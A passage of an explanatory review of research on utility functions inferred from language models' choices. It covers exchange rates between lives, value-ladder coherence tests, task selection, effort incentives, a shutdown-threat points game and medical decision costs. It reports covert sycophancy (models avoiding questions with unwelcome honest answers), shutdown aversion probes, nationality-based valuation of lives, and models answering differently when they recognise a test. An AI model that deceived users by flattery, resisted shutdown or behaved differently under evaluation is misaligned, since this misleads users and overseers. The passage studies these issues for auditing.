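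Hardly anyone would defend ranking human lives by nationality, and presumably no developer wanted a model to do it. But the utility function behind this ranking passes the coherence tests. A function that valued all lives equally could pass them too, so the tests provide no evidence about which of the two a model has.

The numbers are less certain than the headline suggests. The original prompt mentioned only the people saved in each option. One critic reran the experiment with the released code and added to the prompt that the people in the other option would die.

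| GPT-4o's implied exchange rate | Original wording | Wording that states who dies |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The critic suggested that models treat the original question as a choice between two pieces of news. News that someone has recovered from an illness also reveals that the person was ill, and how bad that is depends on how common the illness is in their country. The paper's first author replied that the team had intended the options as news, but that people die of terminal illness everywhere, so the news should have no such implications. The author also said that the rates came much closer to one when models reasoned before answering, and accepted that the models do not have a single utility function.

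Mazeika and colleagues had checked whether wording affected the utilities. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, changed the option labels and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions in GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. However, shrinking every gap between utilities by the same proportion leaves the correlation unchanged but can change an exchange rate a great deal, because the rate depends exponentially on the gap. The fall from 6.2 to 1.7 corresponds to a fall in the gap from 1.82 to 0.53, measured in units of a. The ranking of outcomes may therefore be quite stable even though the exchange rates are not.

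The claim that GPT-4o is selfish is also doubtful. In a smaller test on GPT-4o-mini, the critic found that the model's choices put a much higher value on extra years of healthy life for "you" when there was no note saying that "you" meant an AI assistant. The model may have answered the original question as if "you" were a person.

### Coherence when the outcomes change

A utility function should also extend to outcomes that differ slightly from those already tested. If a model prefers a 10% fall in poverty to a new apartment, it should normally also prefer a 20% fall to that apartment. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built a test on this principle. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They kept 100 of these seven-step "value ladders" after people and another language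 model had checked them.

They then compared every step with 30 fixed statements, asking each question 20 times. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gave seven win rates, which should never fall as the outcome improves. A sequence such as 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75%, 90% passes, but would fail if the fifth figure were 48%. The table shows the share of sequences that passed for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

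| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This test is much stricter than the one Mazeika and colleagues used, which could explain why the results seem to conflict. Each sequence has six steps up, and a sequence fails if it contains even one small dip. If each step had an independent 90% chance of avoiding a dip, only 53% of sequences would pass, which is close to Mini's result without reasoning. A model can therefore be about 90% accurate on single pairs and still fail nearly half the sequences. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the test is unforgiving and supplement it with measures of the overall trend.

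The disagreement about scale is harder to explain. The full GPT-5.4 did worse than Mini with and without reasoning, and Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not come from capability. But in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) found that cycles became rarer as capability increased across 20 models from ten providers. Both findings may be right, since a trend across many models can have exceptions within one family. An auditor still can't assume that the larger of two models has more coherent preferences.

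### Choosing a task and working at it

Wang and colleagues object that most earlier studies record what models say they would prefer when the choice has no consequences. In their experiments, a model has to carry out the task it chooses. They had models choose between a short and a long version of the same task, between two questions to answer, and between two pieces of professional work. They then fitted Elo scores like those for the maze agents, with a separate term for any tendency to pick the first or second option.

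Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, even when the amount of text was the same. They also tended to choose "leisure" questions, which the researchers had constructed by letting models write on any topic and then working out what question would prompt each text. The second result may show only that models pick questions whose answers they were already likely to write.

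Wang and colleagues call their most worrying result covert sycophancy. Models avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The effect was −310 Elo points, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. The preference would rarely show in ordinary chat, because the user decides what to ask. It could matter more for an agent that decides which of a company's customer complaints to answer first.

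In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) studied whether models work harder for a result they prefer, which is different from preferring a task. They first fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, over four kinds of outcome: saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, or animals of different species, and political policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts, as entries in a competition. The researchers told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other.

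Three language models judged each pair of entries without being shown the promises. Zhou and Ackerman varied the prompts in other ways to check that the models being tested could do better or worse and that the judges would detect the difference.

| First prompt compared with second | Wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
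| Plea for effort, no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause, no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome made no clear difference to the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the plea for effort improved it in 25. The models could therefore have done better work, but they did not do so to obtain what they had ranked highly. The experiment's 8,400 pairs of entries were also enough to rule out all but a small average effect.

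In the last row, however, promising a harmful consequence did change the quality of the work. In three of the four kinds of outcome, even the low-ranked option saved lives, so the models were choosing between two good causes. Developers had probably trained the models to oppose the harmful causes. A consequence may need to be much worse than anything in the fitted rankings before it affects how well a model writes.

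*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama and colleagues, 2026) is the closest earlier study. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. This fits with the other results if preferences mainly affect what a model selects or recommends and have little effect on how well it does the work.

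Preferences inferred from a model's answers in one setting can fail to predict its choices in another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions and used them to predict choices in the last round of several games, where planning ahead could have no effect. The predictions were still inaccurate, most consistently about how much money the model would take for itself.

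### Points against shutdown

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) used a game in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. The researchers told the model to maximise its points but warned that picking 3 would also bring something unpleasant, such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight, at an intensity from 0 to 10. In another version, picking 2 brought free time. A model that cares about both points and shutdown should give up the third point once the threat is severe enough.

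Mikaelson and colleagues tested eight models in six versions of the game, with 50 trials at each intensity. They detected no trade-off in 26 of the 48 combinations of model and version (54.2%). They classed five (10.4%) as showing meaningful coherence, though the paper's introduction gives 8.3% and mentions seven models. They conclude that current systems lack unified preferences.

That conclusion is too strong for some of the combinations. A model that picks 3 every time is coherent. It may put no weight on shutdown, be following the instruction to maximise points, or not believe that a game can shut it down. The irregular patterns are better evidence of incoherence. Mikaelson and colleagues found unstable transitions in 45.8% of combinations, where a small change in the threat could change the choice in ways that no steady trade-off would explain.

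Their result does not directly contradict that of Mazeika and colleagues, who asked the model which of two outcomes it preferred and gave it no other goal. But users and developers nearly always give a model a goal, so the game is closer to normal use in this respect.

### Costs that models act on and costs that they report

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of models' statements with their choices. The researchers gave GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout simplified cases of heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. The model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked how probable the illness was.

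They needed the probabilities because a decision depends on beliefs as well as preferences. Leave deferral aside, and suppose that a model diagnoses an illness whenever it believes the probability is above 20%. At exactly 20%, the two possible errors must be equally bad on average:

0.8 × cost of a false alarm = 0.2 × cost of a missed illness.

The model therefore treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. If its actual belief in those borderline cases were 40%, the same decisions would imply a ratio of only 1.5. Yamin and colleagues used the model's stated probability as a stand-in for its belief, and found that asking for the probability in other ways made no significant difference.

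They then fitted the costs with the noisy-choice formula of Bayesian IRL. The models' decisions were substantially, but not perfectly, consistent with the fitted costs, but every model had trouble describing those costs when asked and adopting different ones specified in the prompt. The fitted costs described the models' behaviour substantially better than the costs the models stated. An auditor who wants to know how a model balances two kinds of error should therefore look at its decisions before asking it.

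In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) seem to have had more success with instructions. They asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. "It was terrible" is informative, "it was amazing" is kind, and "it wasn't amazing" protects the friend's feelings while hinting at the truth. The researchers fitted a utility function with three weights, for being informative, being kind and appearing to have a particular balance of the two.

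When a prompt told the models to be informative or kind, the weights shifted in the expected direction, and by more than they do in people. This is compatible with what Yamin and colleagues found, because it's easier to move a preference in the right direction than to set a ratio exactly. Both studies suggest that a fitted utility describes a model under a particular prompt. If one line in the prompt can change the weights, an auditor has to fit them again for each product that uses the model.

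Reasoning before answering has a similar effect. In Murthy and colleagues' study, models that reasoned gave more weight to information and less to kindness. Reasoning also made GPT-5.4's answers more orderly on the value ladders and, according to Mantas Mazeika, lead author on *Utility Engineering*, reduced the differences in value between lives. An auditor may therefore infer a different objective from a model's quick answers than from those it gives after reasoning.

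### What the scores may reflect

The form of the question may explain part of the gap between answers and behaviour. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it always answered "A", whichever option that was. It chose consistently when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow it, and treating such cases as ties made their utilities markedly more accurate. But an agent in real use sees each choice once, with the options in one order. If it is nearly indifferent, that order may decide what it does, and utilities averaged over both orders will not show this.

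Models may also copy human choices. In an experiment in *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), models saw that people had chosen 28 units of one invented currency over 26 of another. Those people may simply have wanted the larger number, so their choice is not evidence that either currency is better. The models still favoured the currency people had chosen when making later choices of their own, nearly as strongly as when people had actually preferred one. GPT-4o inferred a human preference in every explanation it gave. A utility function fitted to such a model might be coherent mainly because it reproduces patterns in human choices. It would still predict the model's answers, but those answers could change if a prompt included different human choices.

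A model's revealed utilities can also change with the role it plays. When Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular American politician, its utility function depended on which politician it was playing. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The same weights can therefore produce several coherent revealed objectives, and a standard audit finds the default assistant's. A model that recognises a test may also answer differently from how it would act elsewhere.

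### Coherent answers to disputed questions

Nearly everyone agrees on how the lives of people of different nationalities should be valued against each other, but other questions have no agreed answer. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked 23 experts which principles an AI tutor should follow and turned their 48 principles into 144 classroom scenarios. GPT-5.1 compared every pair of scenarios ten times, giving 102,960 answers. Only 0.22% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A fitted utility function predicted 92.79% of the preferences.

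GPT-5.1 largely agreed with the experts where they agreed with one another, and differed from them mainly where they were divided. Its answers prioritized responding to a learner's emotions. Of the 17 experts who considered who should provide emotional support, only one wanted the AI to do it directly, eight wanted the AI to refer the learner to a person, and eight thought both approaches mattered, depending on the context. GPT-5.1's position was about as coherent as possible, but the experts had not agreed on a standard for judging whether it was aligned.

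Mazeika and colleagues propose supplying a standard by retraining a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly. They simulated the assembly by having another language model answer each question as six citizens with profiles drawn from American census data. After retraining, Llama 3.1 8B's choices matched the assembly's majority on 90.6% of test questions, up from 73.2%. The share of open questions on which its answer matched its own highest-ranked option fell slightly, from 36.6% to 30.0%.

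Developers can change the utilities that a model's answers reveal, but it is uncertain whether this also changes what the model does, since Zhou and Ackerman's models did no better work for the outcomes they ranked highly. If a developer removed the difference in how a model's answers value American and Japanese lives, an auditor who repeated the same questions would no longer find it. To learn whether the model treats people from the two countries equally, the auditor would have to give it work that affects them, such as sorting requests for medical aid, and compare its decisions.
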